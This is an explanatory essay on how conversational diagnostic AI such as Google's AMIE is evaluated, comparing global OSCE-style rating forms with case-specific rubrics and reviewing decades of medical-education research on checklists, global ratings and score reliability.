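# Case-specific rubrics and global OSCE-style scores for judging conversational diagnostic AI

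## How a simulated consultation is scored

Conversational diagnostic AI is software that interviews a patient roughly as a doctor would, usually by text chat and more recently over a video call. It asks about symptoms, works out which illnesses could explain them and recommends tests and treatment. Researchers mostly test these systems with actors who have learned a patient's story. Each actor talks to the AI system and then to a human doctor, and reviewers score both consultations.

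The score depends heavily on the rubric, the scoring guide that reviewers fill in. Each scored line of a rubric is a criterion. A *global rubric* has the same rating questions for every patient, while a *case-specific rubric* lists what the doctor should ask, notice, conclude and advise for one particular patient. Medical educators had argued about the two kinds for decades before anyone used them to score software.

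Much of the AI work comes from Google, which developed the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system for diagnostic conversation. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians (PCPs) over text chat. Actors played each case twice, once to AMIE and once to a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which.

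### Inside a station

The format comes from the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a practical exam in which candidates rotate through timed stations, meeting a patient actor at each. Older clinical exams gave each student a different patient and a different examiner, so a bad mark might reflect the patient or the examiner as much as the student. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, raised concerns about variation between markers as early as 1947, according to the University of Edinburgh (2024). The OSCE, introduced in 1975, gave every candidate the same conditions and structured questions.

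Modern stations are short. In *How to be an OSCE Examiner*, Bismilla, Gilchrist and Leung (2026) explain that University of Toronto students typically get two minutes to read the instructions on the door, eight with the patient and two for the examiner's questions. Examiners score on a tablet and must not change the case, nod or smile. The UK exam for doctors who trained abroad has 16 scenarios of eight minutes each, according to the GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*.

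The score depends heavily on the patient actor's script. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) print one in full in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, their study of AMIE on video calls. The patient, Maria Lopez, is 38 and opens by describing a dull ache in her upper stomach that has lasted a week. She reveals most other details only when asked, including the key fact that she has taken ibuprofen almost daily for two weeks for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can inflame the stomach lining. If the actor mentioned the ibuprofen at the start, the consultation wouldn't show whether the doctor would have asked about medicines.

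The script also covers red flags that Lopez does *not* have, such as vomiting blood or unexplained weight loss. Red flags are signs of something dangerous, here perhaps a bleeding ulcer or cancer, and a careful doctor asks about them even though the answer is usually no.

In AI studies, the examiner usually isn't in the room during the consultation. Nagda and colleagues had 20 physicians review the recordings and transcripts afterwards. These reviewers also read a questionnaire in which AMIE or the doctor had listed up to ten possible diagnoses and written a management plan, a rough equivalent of the examiner's questions in Toronto. In other studies, the actors fill in the scoring form straight after the call. A large language model can also do the scoring, and Nagda and colleagues used one for their pilot.

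### Two kinds of line

The global form that matters most for what follows is TelePACES. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) adapted it for video consultations from the questions of PACES, a British exam for physicians. Four of its questions appear below beside lines from the case-specific rubric for Maria Lopez, whose diagnosis is gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining.

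| Subject | Global question (TelePACES), 1 to 5 | Case-specific criterion (gastritis) |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint | "To what extent did the doctor elicit the presenting complaint?" | "Asks about onset, duration, and location of discomfort" (1 point) |
| Medicines | "To what extent did the doctor elicit the medication history?" | "Reviews medication history, especially NSAIDs" (1 point) |
| Diagnosis | "To what extent did the doctor construct a sensible differential diagnosis?" | "Recognizes likely gastritis, possibly NSAID-induced" (2 points) |
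| Plan | How far the doctor chose a comprehensive, sensible and appropriate management plan | "Stops or minimizes NSAID use and switches to safer alternative" (1 point) |

The presenting complaint is the problem that brought the patient in, and a differential diagnosis is the list of illnesses that could explain it. NSAIDs are the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen.

TelePACES describes only the two ends of each scale. For the presenting complaint, a 1 means that the doctor "appears unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional", and a 5 means that the doctor is thorough, systematic and fluent. Reviewers decide for themselves what separates a 3 from a 4. To compare these ratings with other scores, Nagda and colleagues convert them to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four, so a 4 becomes 0.75.

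The gastritis list adds up to 20 points. Reviewers mark each criterion as fully met, partially met or not met, for full, half or no credit, and the score is the sum. Shah and colleagues similarly score each criterion in their own case-specific lists as 0, 1 or 2.

The two methods differ mainly in who decides what counts as good care, and when. A reviewer using the global form must decide, while scoring, what a thorough medication history would be for a woman with stomach pain. With the case-specific list, the clinicians who wrote the case have already decided that the history must cover NSAIDs, and the reviewer checks whether it did. But the same gastritis list also gives a point for explaining the probable cause "clearly to patient", and scoring that takes about as much judgement as anything in TelePACES.

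### What "OSCE-style" leaves out

Human OSCEs have long used case-specific checklists, often alongside a global rating of the same student at the same station. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, studied a Saudi exam in which examiners went through a task list during each station and gave a global rating out of five at the end. Case-specific scoring therefore predates its use in AI evaluation, although AI researchers tend to describe the global form, which they also call "general" or "universal", as the one that comes from OSCEs.

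In the GMC's *A sample OSCE station*, a 45-year-old man telephones about head pain. The examiner marks three broad domains, one of which is interpersonal skills. But to pass, the candidate also has to ask about triggers and any injury, and identify migraine as a possible diagnosis. A group of clinicians can choose such case-specific items. For a case of palpitations in *Evaluation of the effect of a new clinical reasoning curriculum*, 16 experienced clinicians picked the symptoms worth asking about, and the nine that most of them chose became the basis for scoring that part of the students' notes.

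PACES itself is a hybrid. The name stands for Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills, according to the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom's *MRCP(UK) Part 2 Clinical Examination (PACES) Examiners Guide* (2025). (Nagda and colleagues use that expansion in one place and "Patient-Centered Communication Scales" in another, apparently by mistake.) At each encounter, two examiners independently rate up to seven general skills as satisfactory, borderline or unsatisfactory. Many of the patients have real physical signs.

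Before any candidate arrives, the two PACES examiners spend at least 30 to 40 minutes agreeing on what a competent candidate should find, say and do with these particular patients. They record this on a sheet from the Royal Colleges of Physicians of the United Kingdom, the *MRCP (UK) Part 2 Clinical Examination (PACES) Examiners’ Calibration Record*, which is for "case specific marking criteria". TelePACES keeps the general skills and extends the scale to five points, but its published form has no place to record the agreed criteria. An "OSCE-style global score" in an AI paper therefore covers one half of the OSCE tradition, and arguably less than half of PACES.

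### Two breathless patients

Shah and colleagues argue for the other half using the example of two patients who are short of breath. One has also gained weight and finds it harder to breathe when lying flat (orthopnea). The other has had three days of breathlessness with a cough and a fever. The first patient's symptoms suggest heart failure, in which fluid builds up in the body, and the second patient's suggest an infection such as pneumonia.

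*Novel Strategies for the Detection of Systolic and Diastolic Heart Failure* sets out the Framingham criteria, under which one major and two minor criteria are enough to diagnose heart failure if no other condition explains them. Breathlessness on ordinary exertion and swelling in both legs are minor criteria, while orthopnea, or breathlessness when lying down, is a major one. The two minor signs alone are therefore not enough for the diagnosis, so the doctor needs to ask what happens when the patient lies down. For the patient with the fever, it is more urgent to ask about phlegm and chills. The global form uses the same item for both patients, the extent to which the doctor elicited the presenting complaint.

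Reviewers using global forms usually know the case. Those in the study by Nagda and colleagues had the full scenario on screen, and a good reviewer who notices a missing question will presumably deduct marks. But the form doesn't require this, and a fluent consultation can make up for the omission. The invented scores in this table show how that could happen. Both consultations are with the patient who has gained weight, but doctor B never asks about chest pain, a possible sign that a heart attack caused the heart failure.

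| Invented example | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Global form (1 to 5)** | | |
| Elicits the presenting complaint | 4 | 4 |
| Explains clearly | 5 | 5 |
| Shows empathy | 4 | 4 |
| Chooses a sensible management plan | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 20 | 17 | 17 |
| **Case-specific form (0 to 2)** | | |
| Asks about breathlessness when lying flat | 2 | 2 |
| Asks how fast the weight has risen | 2 | 2 |
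| Asks about chest pain | 2 | 0 |
| Recognises likely heart failure | 2 | 2 |
| Arranges assessment the same day | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 10 | 10 | 8 |

Doctor A might get a 4 for taking a complete but slightly clumsy history, and doctor B might get a 4 for a polished but incomplete one.

The case-specific form separates them, but the danger that is visible in a single line of the form is mostly lost in the total. Doctor B's eight out of ten is a respectable mark, and forgetting to ask how fast the weight had risen would have led to the same score. Real rubrics have this problem too. In the gastritis list, screening for red flags is worth one point out of 20, the same as dietary advice, although two more points go to ruling out urgent conditions.

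The marking rule can also give credit despite an omission. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Overview of Simulated Office Oral (SOO) Structure and Marking* (2023) describes a certification case, from an exam similar to the OSCE, in which a 55-year-old cleaner gets breathless on stairs. Under "ruling out other causes", the scheme lists five points: chest pain, breathlessness at night, asthma, weight loss and coughing up blood. Candidates get credit for the area if they address at least half of them, so someone who asks only about the last three would qualify without asking about chest pain.

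### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a result would be if a different reviewer scored the same consultation or the candidate faced a different set of cases. Inter-rater reliability measures consistency between reviewers. Exam researchers also report Cronbach's alpha, which is high when candidates who do well at one station tend to do well at the others. Khan and Khan treat 0.7 as the acceptable minimum.

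A score is valid if it measures what people want to use it to judge, such as whether a patient would have been safe. A score can be very reliable without being valid. Reviewers who counted the doctor's questions would agree almost perfectly but learn little about safety. Two reviewers could also agree perfectly by giving both doctors A and B a 17, even though that score hides the missing question. Validity is harder to check in a simulation because the actor isn't ill, so there is no medical outcome to compare with the score.

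### Kendall's tau

Studies that compare several AI systems often care more about which one comes out ahead than about the exact marks. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of items. A pair is concordant if both reviewers put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree about it. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and, where *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs,

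τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

The result runs from −1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to +1 when they are identical.

Suppose one reviewer ranks three systems X, Y, Z and another ranks them Y, X, Z. They agree on two of the three pairs, since both place X and Y above Z, and disagree on the order of X and Y. Tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. With three systems and no ties, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and a reviewer who ranked at random would match the other perfectly one time in six. A single trio is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need many of them.

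Ten outputs make 45 pairs. If 32 are concordant and 13 discordant, the two reviewers agree on 71% of the pairs, and tau is (32 − 13)/45, or 0.42. Tau is lower than the percentage because it subtracts the disagreements from the agreements.

Five-point scales produce many ties, so tau needs a correction, usually tau-b. Tau-b keeps *C* − *D* as the numerator but divides it by √[(*P* − *T*₁)(*P* − *T*₂)], where *P* is the total number of pairs and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second reviewers scored as equal. If one reviewer ranks X, Y, Z and the other ties X and Y ahead of Z, two pairs are concordant and none is discordant. Plain tau would be 2/3, or 0.67, while tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82, because the tie between X and Y lowers tau-b less. Shah and colleagues used tau-b in their May 2026 study, which applied both kinds of form to the same consultations.

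Both versions depend only on the order of the scores, so a reviewer who gives three systems 90, 70 and 50 agrees perfectly, by this measure, with one who gives them 52, 51 and 50.

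## 1979 to 2025: medical examiners compare checklists with global ratings

The first OSCEs relied heavily on checklists. In the 1975 original, an examiner watched a student listen for a faulty heart valve and ticked yes or no beside steps such as counting the pulse with a watch and sitting the patient up. The examiners had agreed on the list beforehand, so in theory any two of them would tick the same boxes for the same student. In earlier exams, examiners had often disagreed. The National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States gave up its clinical oral exam after finding that its examiners' marks correlated poorly.

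The inventors soon expanded the yes-or-no checklist with a middle column for steps the student performed unsatisfactorily, and added a five-point grade for general proficiency near the bottom of the sheet. Examiners had therefore tried both kinds of score on one page by 1979, when the first complete description of the exam appeared. The checklist was still the part meant to make the marking objective.

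Van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991) pointed out in *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity* that this hope confused the goal of scores free from personal influence with a set of techniques for reducing error, which they called "objectification". They reviewed studies that compared objectified exams with more subjective ones, and found that the objectified scores weren't inherently more reliable. They also warned that such methods could fill an exam with trivial content. A yes-or-no item for whether a student gave their name is much easier to write than one for whether the patient felt able to talk.

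### Surgeons at the bench

The best-known figures supporting global ratings come from surgery. In *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) examined 53 general surgery residents, who were qualified doctors with one to six years of specialty training. Each resident performed parts of operations on bench models at eight 15-minute stations.

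Two qualified surgeons marked every station. One filled in a checklist for the task and then a global rating scale, while the other used only the global scale. The researchers could therefore test whether completing a checklist first improved an examiner's overall judgement.

Filling in the checklist first made no detectable difference to the global ratings. Cronbach's alpha, which measures consistency across stations, was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global rating that followed it and 0.85 for the global rating on its own. Regehr and colleagues tested validity by measuring how well the scores predicted a resident's level of training, using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The checklist alone accounted for 58% of the variation in training level, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Combining both surgeons' global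 ratings gave 73%, which was not significantly better than either one alone. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used the scores to predict independent ratings of the finished surgical work.

Regehr and colleagues concluded that global ratings by experts suit this kind of exam better than checklists. The evidence is fairly convincing for surgical technique. An experienced surgeon can see how smoothly someone ties a knot, while a yes-or-no checklist item records only whether the knot was tied.

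Medical educators cite this study on patient interviewing and diagnosis, although the exam involved neither. *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?* (Wood and Pugh, 2019) lists it among the sources for the common belief that experienced clinicians lose checklist marks because they take shortcuts to the diagnosis. The direct evidence for that belief comes from a smaller study of a quite different task.

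### Why experienced doctors scored worst

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placement, 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each interviewed two patient actors with psychiatric problems. The family physicians scored best on the global rating, which combined five five-point scales, but worst on the checklist, where even the students outscored them.

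The usual explanation is that experts need fewer questions. A student who meets an unfamiliar problem works through everything that might be relevant. An experienced doctor recognises a familiar pattern, asks the few questions that would distinguish the likely causes, and stops. On a 20-question checklist, a student who asked 16 of the questions would score 80%, while a doctor who reached the diagnosis after nine would score 45%.

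This is plausible and fits psychological theories that experts store a picture of how each disease usually presents, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) coded every utterance in videos of three groups with the same make-up, again in two 15-minute interviews each. Questions made up 76% of what the clerks said and 67% of what the experts said. All groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or more than 90 per interview. At 90 utterances per interview, the clerks would have asked about 68 questions and the experts about 60. The only statistically significant difference between the groups was in how they used summary statements.

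So these experts weren't especially terse. They may have lost marks partly because the checklists omitted some of what doctors say. About a third of all utterances were things such as empathic comments, information for the patient and summaries, which earn no credit on a checklist that only counts questions.

Exam technique may also have played a part. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) describes earlier research by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on the global form. They asked rapid closed questions, while students who expected global ratings asked more open ones and paid more attention to the patient. Clerks and residents are closer to their exams than family physicians are, so they might have adapted their technique to the form they expected.

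Whatever the cause, two psychiatric interviews are weak evidence for a general rule, although the finding has since come up in arguments about AI results too. An earlier eight-station psychiatry exam by the same research group had a milder result. Wood and Pugh report that residents scored higher than clerks on the global ratings and about the same on the checklists.

### Ottawa looks again

Wood and Pugh tested the rule on a broader set of cases. Internal medicine residents at the University of Ottawa take a nine-station OSCE every year, with new cases each time. The researchers used the results from 2014 to 2016, which covered 27 stations and 73 to 86 residents a year. For each station, they checked whether scores rose from the first year of residency to the fourth.

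At just one station out of 27, the ratings rose with training while the checklist scores stayed flat, as would be expected if checklists couldn't detect expertise. At 13 stations both scores rose equally, and at most of the others neither rose.

Wood and Pugh suggest that checklists have improved since the 1990s. Checklist writers used to list every step a doctor could take, and now they more often include only the key features of the case, as in the Ottawa study. Difficulty could also matter, because an expert has little chance to stand out on an easy case. The two psychiatric interviews of 1999 were written for clerks, while the Ottawa stations were for fourth-year residents.

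There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. A single examiner filled in both forms at each station, so either score may have influenced the other. Also, most of the differences by training level came from structured orals, in which the resident shows an examiner how they would gather information, diagnose and plan. Ten of the 12 oral stations separated junior from senior residents, but none of the three communication stations did. The Ottawa data are decent evidence that a checklist can detect clinical reasoning, but they provide little evidence about interviewing.

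### One examiner, two forms

In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) avoided having the same examiner score a student by both methods. All 96 medical students went through the same eight stations, but 39 were scored with detailed checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station. The two methods were equally reliable, both between raters and between stations, and correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

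*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found 45 studies that had used both kinds of form on the same trainees, with 1,819 trainees in total. In 39 of the studies, the same person completed both forms. Across the 16 studies that reported a correlation between the two scores, the average was 0.76, so either score accounted for about 58% of the variation in the other. The pooled reliability figures were as follows:

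| Consistency | Checklist | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well using checklists and global ratings, which undercuts both the early hope for checklists and the later scorn for them. Global scores were more consistent across items and stations, which is useful for ranking candidates by overall ability. But high consistency between items can also mean that the examiner formed one impression and based every item's score on it. Ilgen and colleagues suspect that checklist scores vary more between stations partly because each station has its own list.

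Wood and Pugh count seven studies in the review where rating scales were better at telling junior trainees from senior ones, two where checklists were better and 25 where there was no difference.

The review has the same weakness as the surgical study, though. It covered mannequins, practice models and virtual reality, mostly for surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation. Ilgen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to thinking and communication.

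More recent comparisons come from ordinary medical school exams, where students talk to patient actors. Mahmoud studied 71 final-year students in Riyadh, who each saw three simulated patients. The examiner scored a checklist and then four broader domains, such as communication and empathy. The totals correlated at 0.86, and in all three groups of students the two forms were almost equally consistent across stations. In one group both had poor consistency, with alphas of 0.43 and 0.46, so the choice of form had little to do with the problem.

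Agreement between checklist scores and global ratings can vary a lot from station to station. In the Saudi exam that Khan and Khan studied, R² between the two ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 at the history-taking stations, which are the closest to what a diagnostic chatbot does. Khan and Khan recommend basing the pass mark on the checklist where the two scores diverge, and using the global rating to help decide borderline cases.

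*Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for global ratings, based on a final exam in Rwanda with 36 students and 15 stations. The overall global and checklist scores had a correlation of 0.92. Examiners failed a student at a station six times on the global rating, but supposedly never on the checklists. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that global ratings discriminate better.

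The scores give some reason for doubt. At one station the checklist scores averaged 76% with a standard deviation of almost 14 points, so one would expect several students to fall below the 64.4% pass mark. At two stations the examiners passed all 36 students on the global rating, even though the checklist scores varied.

### Two differences at once

Most of this research changes two things at once. The checklists are typically written for one task and marked yes or no, while the global scales are typically worded for any task and graded by quality. When the global scale does better, the grading could be the reason, in which case the result is not an argument against writing criteria for a particular case.

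A University of Ottawa thesis, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, comes closer to separating the effect of graded scoring from that of case-specific content. It uses data from 1,587 candidates in a medical licensing exam who saw two patients, one with depression and one with delirium. For each case, one physician scored a checklist and another scored a rating scale, both written for that case. The rating scales had internal consistencies of 0.87 and 0.79, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists. Graded scoring therefore seems to improve internal consistency even when both forms are specific to the same case.

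The rating scores correlated most closely with a separate scale for how the candidate interacted with the patient, so the examiners may have been partly rating bedside manner when they meant to rate clinical skill.

Checklists can also benefit from graded items. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound with 45 physicians, the checklist scored each item on a five-point scale. Both the checklist and the global ratings distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Wood and Pugh's rating scales were likewise specific to the task, so their study doesn't compare a checklist with one universal form either.

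The case-specific rubrics in AI studies usually allow partial credit, as the gastritis list does with its half marks, so the old complaint that yes-or-no items lose information only partly applies to them. Whether the complaint about rewarding thoroughness applies depends on which items a rubric includes.

### One case is a poor guide to the next

For examiners who argued over forms, the variation in a student's performance from case to case was often a bigger problem. A student who handles chest pain well may do badly with a confused elderly patient, because clinical skill depends heavily on knowledge of the particular condition. Researchers call this case specificity or content specificity. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for researchers, makes the strong claim that few skills, if any, carry over from one task to another.

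Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, note that the correlation between a candidate's scores on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3. A standard result in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the consequences. If scores on any two cases correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of the mean score over *k* cases is

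R = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* at 0.2, one case gives a reliability of 0.2 and ten cases give 2/2.8, or 0.71. Examiners often want at least 0.8 when a lot depends on the result.

| Average correlation between cases | Reliability with 10 cases | Reliability with 20 cases | Cases needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 10 |

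Perfect agreement between raters wouldn't change these numbers much, because examiners can't predict well from one case how a candidate would handle the next.

In *Assessing professional competence*, van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005) argue that the OSCE worked because its short stations let each student meet many cases and many examiners, although its designers credited structure and standardisation. One hour of OSCE testing gave a reliability of 0.54 and four hours gave 0.82. Conventional oral exams based on patient cases, which are much less standardised, reached 0.50 and 0.82 over the same times. Each figure comes from a single study, so they warn against using them to rank the methods. They also cite a review that found that seven to 11 global ratings are enough for a reliable estimate of a doctor's competence.

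An experiment with veterinary students allows a more direct comparison between adding raters and adding cases. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) had 12 raters score videos of 12 students at four stations, which included putting a halter on a cow and bandaging a horse. They then estimated the reliability of other designs. The figures below are for global ratings.

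| Design | Experienced raters | Novice raters |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, four stations | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Two raters, four stations | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| One rater, eight stations | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Doubling the number of stations helps slightly more than adding a second rater at each station, although both double the number of ratings. With checklists, the gap was larger for novices (0.44 against 0.35) and disappeared for experienced raters. However, the raters always completed the checklist first, which might have improved their global ratings.

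All of this affects how a research team should use its time, though it doesn't settle which form is better. A global form can be reused on the next patient, while a checklist has to be written again and, as Ilgen and colleagues point out, validated again. If writing better checklists leaves time for fewer cases, the final score could easily become less reliable. A study with only a few scenarios can't show whether software varies from case to case as much as people do.

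### Giving the important lines more weight

Examiners can penalize a dangerous omission like doctor B's more heavily than a trivial one. Under the key-features approach, they list only the steps that matter most in the case and can give some of them extra points.

Suppose a checklist has ten items worth one point each. A candidate who misses only the question about chest pain gets 90%. If that question is worth four points, the total rises to 13 and the same candidate gets nine of them, or 69%. The candidate now fails if the pass mark is 70% but still passes if it is 60%. Weighting an item therefore increases the penalty for missing it but doesn't guarantee a fail. To guarantee one, examiners need a separate rule that nobody passes without the critical step, as in the GMC's headache station.

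Many test researchers think weighting checklist items is a waste of effort because it barely changes pass rates or overall reliability. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, agree about the averages but also looked at individual students. They rescored a 13-station final-year exam taken by more than 250 candidates at Leeds, replacing the weighted marks with simple ones. The overall pass rate rose from 88.9% to 89.7%.

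The decision changed for eight students, or 3% of the total. Homer and colleagues estimate that these eight were about 30% of the students near the pass mark. Five met the standard only under the simple marks and three only under the weighted ones. Students who fell short had to take another 12 stations. With the weights, reliability was marginally higher and the checklist scores agreed better with the examiners' global grades. The simple scheme also removed partial credit from some items, so the weights may not account for all of the difference.

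Doctors often disagree about what belongs on a checklist and how much each item should count, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*. The article cites a review of 29 papers on these exams, only 41% of which described how their checklists were developed.

A more careful example is the *Bronchiolitis Simulation Module in the Pediatric Preclerkship Educational Exercises (PRECEDE) Curriculum*, a training case about a lung infection in infants. Experts agreed on its checklist of 19 weighted items through a modified Delphi process, a structured way of reaching consensus. Fourteen of the items involve timing, and each has a description of what counts as done, partly or incorrectly done, and not done. The paper reports strong agreement between raters who had little or no training.

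Dankbaar and colleagues got much worse results with lists of critical decisions. They studied Dutch residents on an emergency care course, each of whom treated one simulated patient. The case-specific lists had 7 to 11 decisions, such as recognising a blocked airway, and raters marked whether each was correct and whether it was timely. Eight raters later scored videos of 22 residents. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timeliness, compared with 0.50 for a single global mark out of ten. To reach a reliability of 0.8, an examiner would need 13 raters for correctness but four for the global mark.

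The raters, who included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians, said afterwards that they disagreed about whether some items were relevant, so the checklists had apparently not settled what good care was before scoring began. The cases were also easy. Live raters had given residents more than 90% on the two that appeared in the videos, and when nearly all candidates score that high, a few disagreements between raters can obscure the real differences between candidates.

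Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists, but their results for a third case, a trauma patient in shock from blood loss, make that harder to accept. Residents in that case got only 40% of the critical decisions both right and on time, compared with more than 90% in each of the other cases. Yet their average global mark was 7.4 out of ten, about the same as for everyone else. Either the checklist demanded too much, or experienced raters gave good marks to doctors who missed or delayed decisions the patient needed.

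## 2024 to 2025: text-based diagnostic AI is judged by OSCE-style scores

Before 2024, researchers who built medical chatbots mostly judged the conversations by measures that had little to do with medicine. Some calculated how many words a reply shared with a reference text, and others asked people to rate qualities such as fluency or relevance. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) used criteria that examiners and regulators already applied to human doctors. After talking to clinicians and OSCE examiners in four countries, the researchers chose to score general skills rather than the details of each case. This was the first AMIE study, and Google's later ones kept most of its scoring forms.

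### From 149 patients to 159

Twenty PCPs and 20 patient actors took part, half of them in India and half in Canada. Two OSCE laboratories linked to medical schools wrote 135 of the 149 scenarios, and the other 14 were sample cases for the UK physicians' exam. The text chats had the same blinded, random-order design as those in the later study by Palepu and colleagues. Each chat lasted at most 20 minutes, and both AMIE and the physicians had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

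After each chat, AMIE or the physician listed three to ten possible diagnoses and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. The actor rated the conversation. A specialist from the relevant field and region then scored both consultations from the transcripts and the written answers, again without knowing which was AMIE's.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the revised version published in *Nature*, added ten scenarios and used three specialists per case instead of one. Both changes answered a referee's objections (peer review file for *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2025). The referee complained that the study seemed to assume every patient was ill, whereas well over 80% of a generalist's work on new symptoms is ruling disease out. The ten new patients therefore had no new worrying disease. One had constipation that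 had already cleared up. AMIE's lead in diagnosis wasn't statistically significant in these cases, but ten are too few to draw a conclusion.

### Four forms and 58 questions

The specialists answered 32 questions about each consultation and the actors answered 26, using four forms between them.

| Form | Who used it | What it covers | Link to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACES | Specialists (16 questions), actors (a few of these) | History taking, explanation, diagnosis, judgement, empathy, patient welfare | None in the wording |
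| GMC patient questionnaire | Actors | Politeness, putting the patient at ease and similar | None |
| Patient-centred communication | Specialists (6 questions), actors (a checklist) | Building a relationship, sharing information, responding to emotions and similar | None |
| Diagnosis and management | Specialists (10 questions) | Diagnoses, tests, treatment, follow-up, escalation, false statements | Answer key and case notes |

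For PACES, the researchers replaced the exam's three grades with a five-point scale and based the instructions on the Royal Colleges' mark sheets. On the patient welfare question, a 5 means that the doctor "Treats patient respectfully, and ensures comfort, safety and dignity". A 1 means that the doctor both causes discomfort and jeopardises the patient's safety, so a doctor who keeps the patient comfortable but endangers them has no obvious score.

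British doctors give the GMC questionnaire to real patients when they have to show that they are still fit to practise. The researchers used it unchanged. The communication form came from a review of good practice in medical interviews, which names six things a doctor should do, such as gathering information and responding to emotions. Specialists gave one mark for each. Actors went through a checklist of behaviours that build a relationship, such as showing interest in the patient as a person. The checklist was still a global form because it was the same for every patient.

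The researchers added the questions on diagnosis and management partly because of how language models fail. A model can recommend the right test and a harmful one in the same answer. Specialists therefore judged separately whether the plan included appropriate tests and whether it avoided inappropriate ones, and did the same for treatments. They also looked for confabulation, meaning statements that were false or relied on information the patient never gave.

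In the *Nature* version, AMIE did significantly better than the physicians on 30 of the specialists' 32 questions and 25 of the actors' 26, up from 28 and 24 in the preprint. The specialists' ratings showed no significant difference in whether the doctor escalated the case appropriately or whether the answers were free of confabulation. In the preprint, they also showed no significant difference in follow-up or in avoiding inappropriate treatment.

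All of these exceptions come from the diagnosis and management form. AMIE did better on all 22 of the specialists' PACES and communication questions in both versions. It may have been better at 22 different things, but a single favourable impression could also have raised every mark, as can happen with global forms in human exams. The "30 of 32" result therefore probably represents far fewer than 30 separate findings.

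The increase from 28 to 30 isn't evidence that AMIE improved either. Apart from the ten extra scenarios, the main change was that three specialists rated each case, and more ratings can make a smaller difference statistically significant.

### The answer key

The scoring was always partly case-specific. Each scenario came with a probable diagnosis and a set of acceptable alternatives, and specialists rated how close the doctor's list of diagnoses came to them, using five options from "unrelated" to "exact match". The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it was at least closely related to the right one.

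The main measure was top-*k* accuracy, the percentage of scenarios in which the correct diagnosis was among the first *k* on the list. AMIE beat the physicians at every *k* from one to ten. The comparison at high values of *k* is rather unfair because AMIE always listed ten diagnoses while the physicians listed 5.4 on average, but AMIE also led on the first diagnosis alone. When a language model matched the listed diagnoses to the correct one instead of the specialists, the trend was the same, but AMIE's lead was significant only when *k* was four or more.

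The scenario packs also contained notes on the ideal tests, the ideal treatment and the important points in the patient's history. One of the British packs, for a patient coughing up blood, lists a chest X-ray, a detailed CT scan, a bronchoscopy (a look inside the airways with a camera) and a breathing test. Specialists could consult these notes while scoring but didn't have to tick anything off.

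How closely a score was tied to the case depended on what was being scored. Specialists checked the diagnosis against an answer key. They judged the management plan with general questions, using notes on what a good plan would contain. They also had notes for history taking, but there was no fixed penalty for a missed question.

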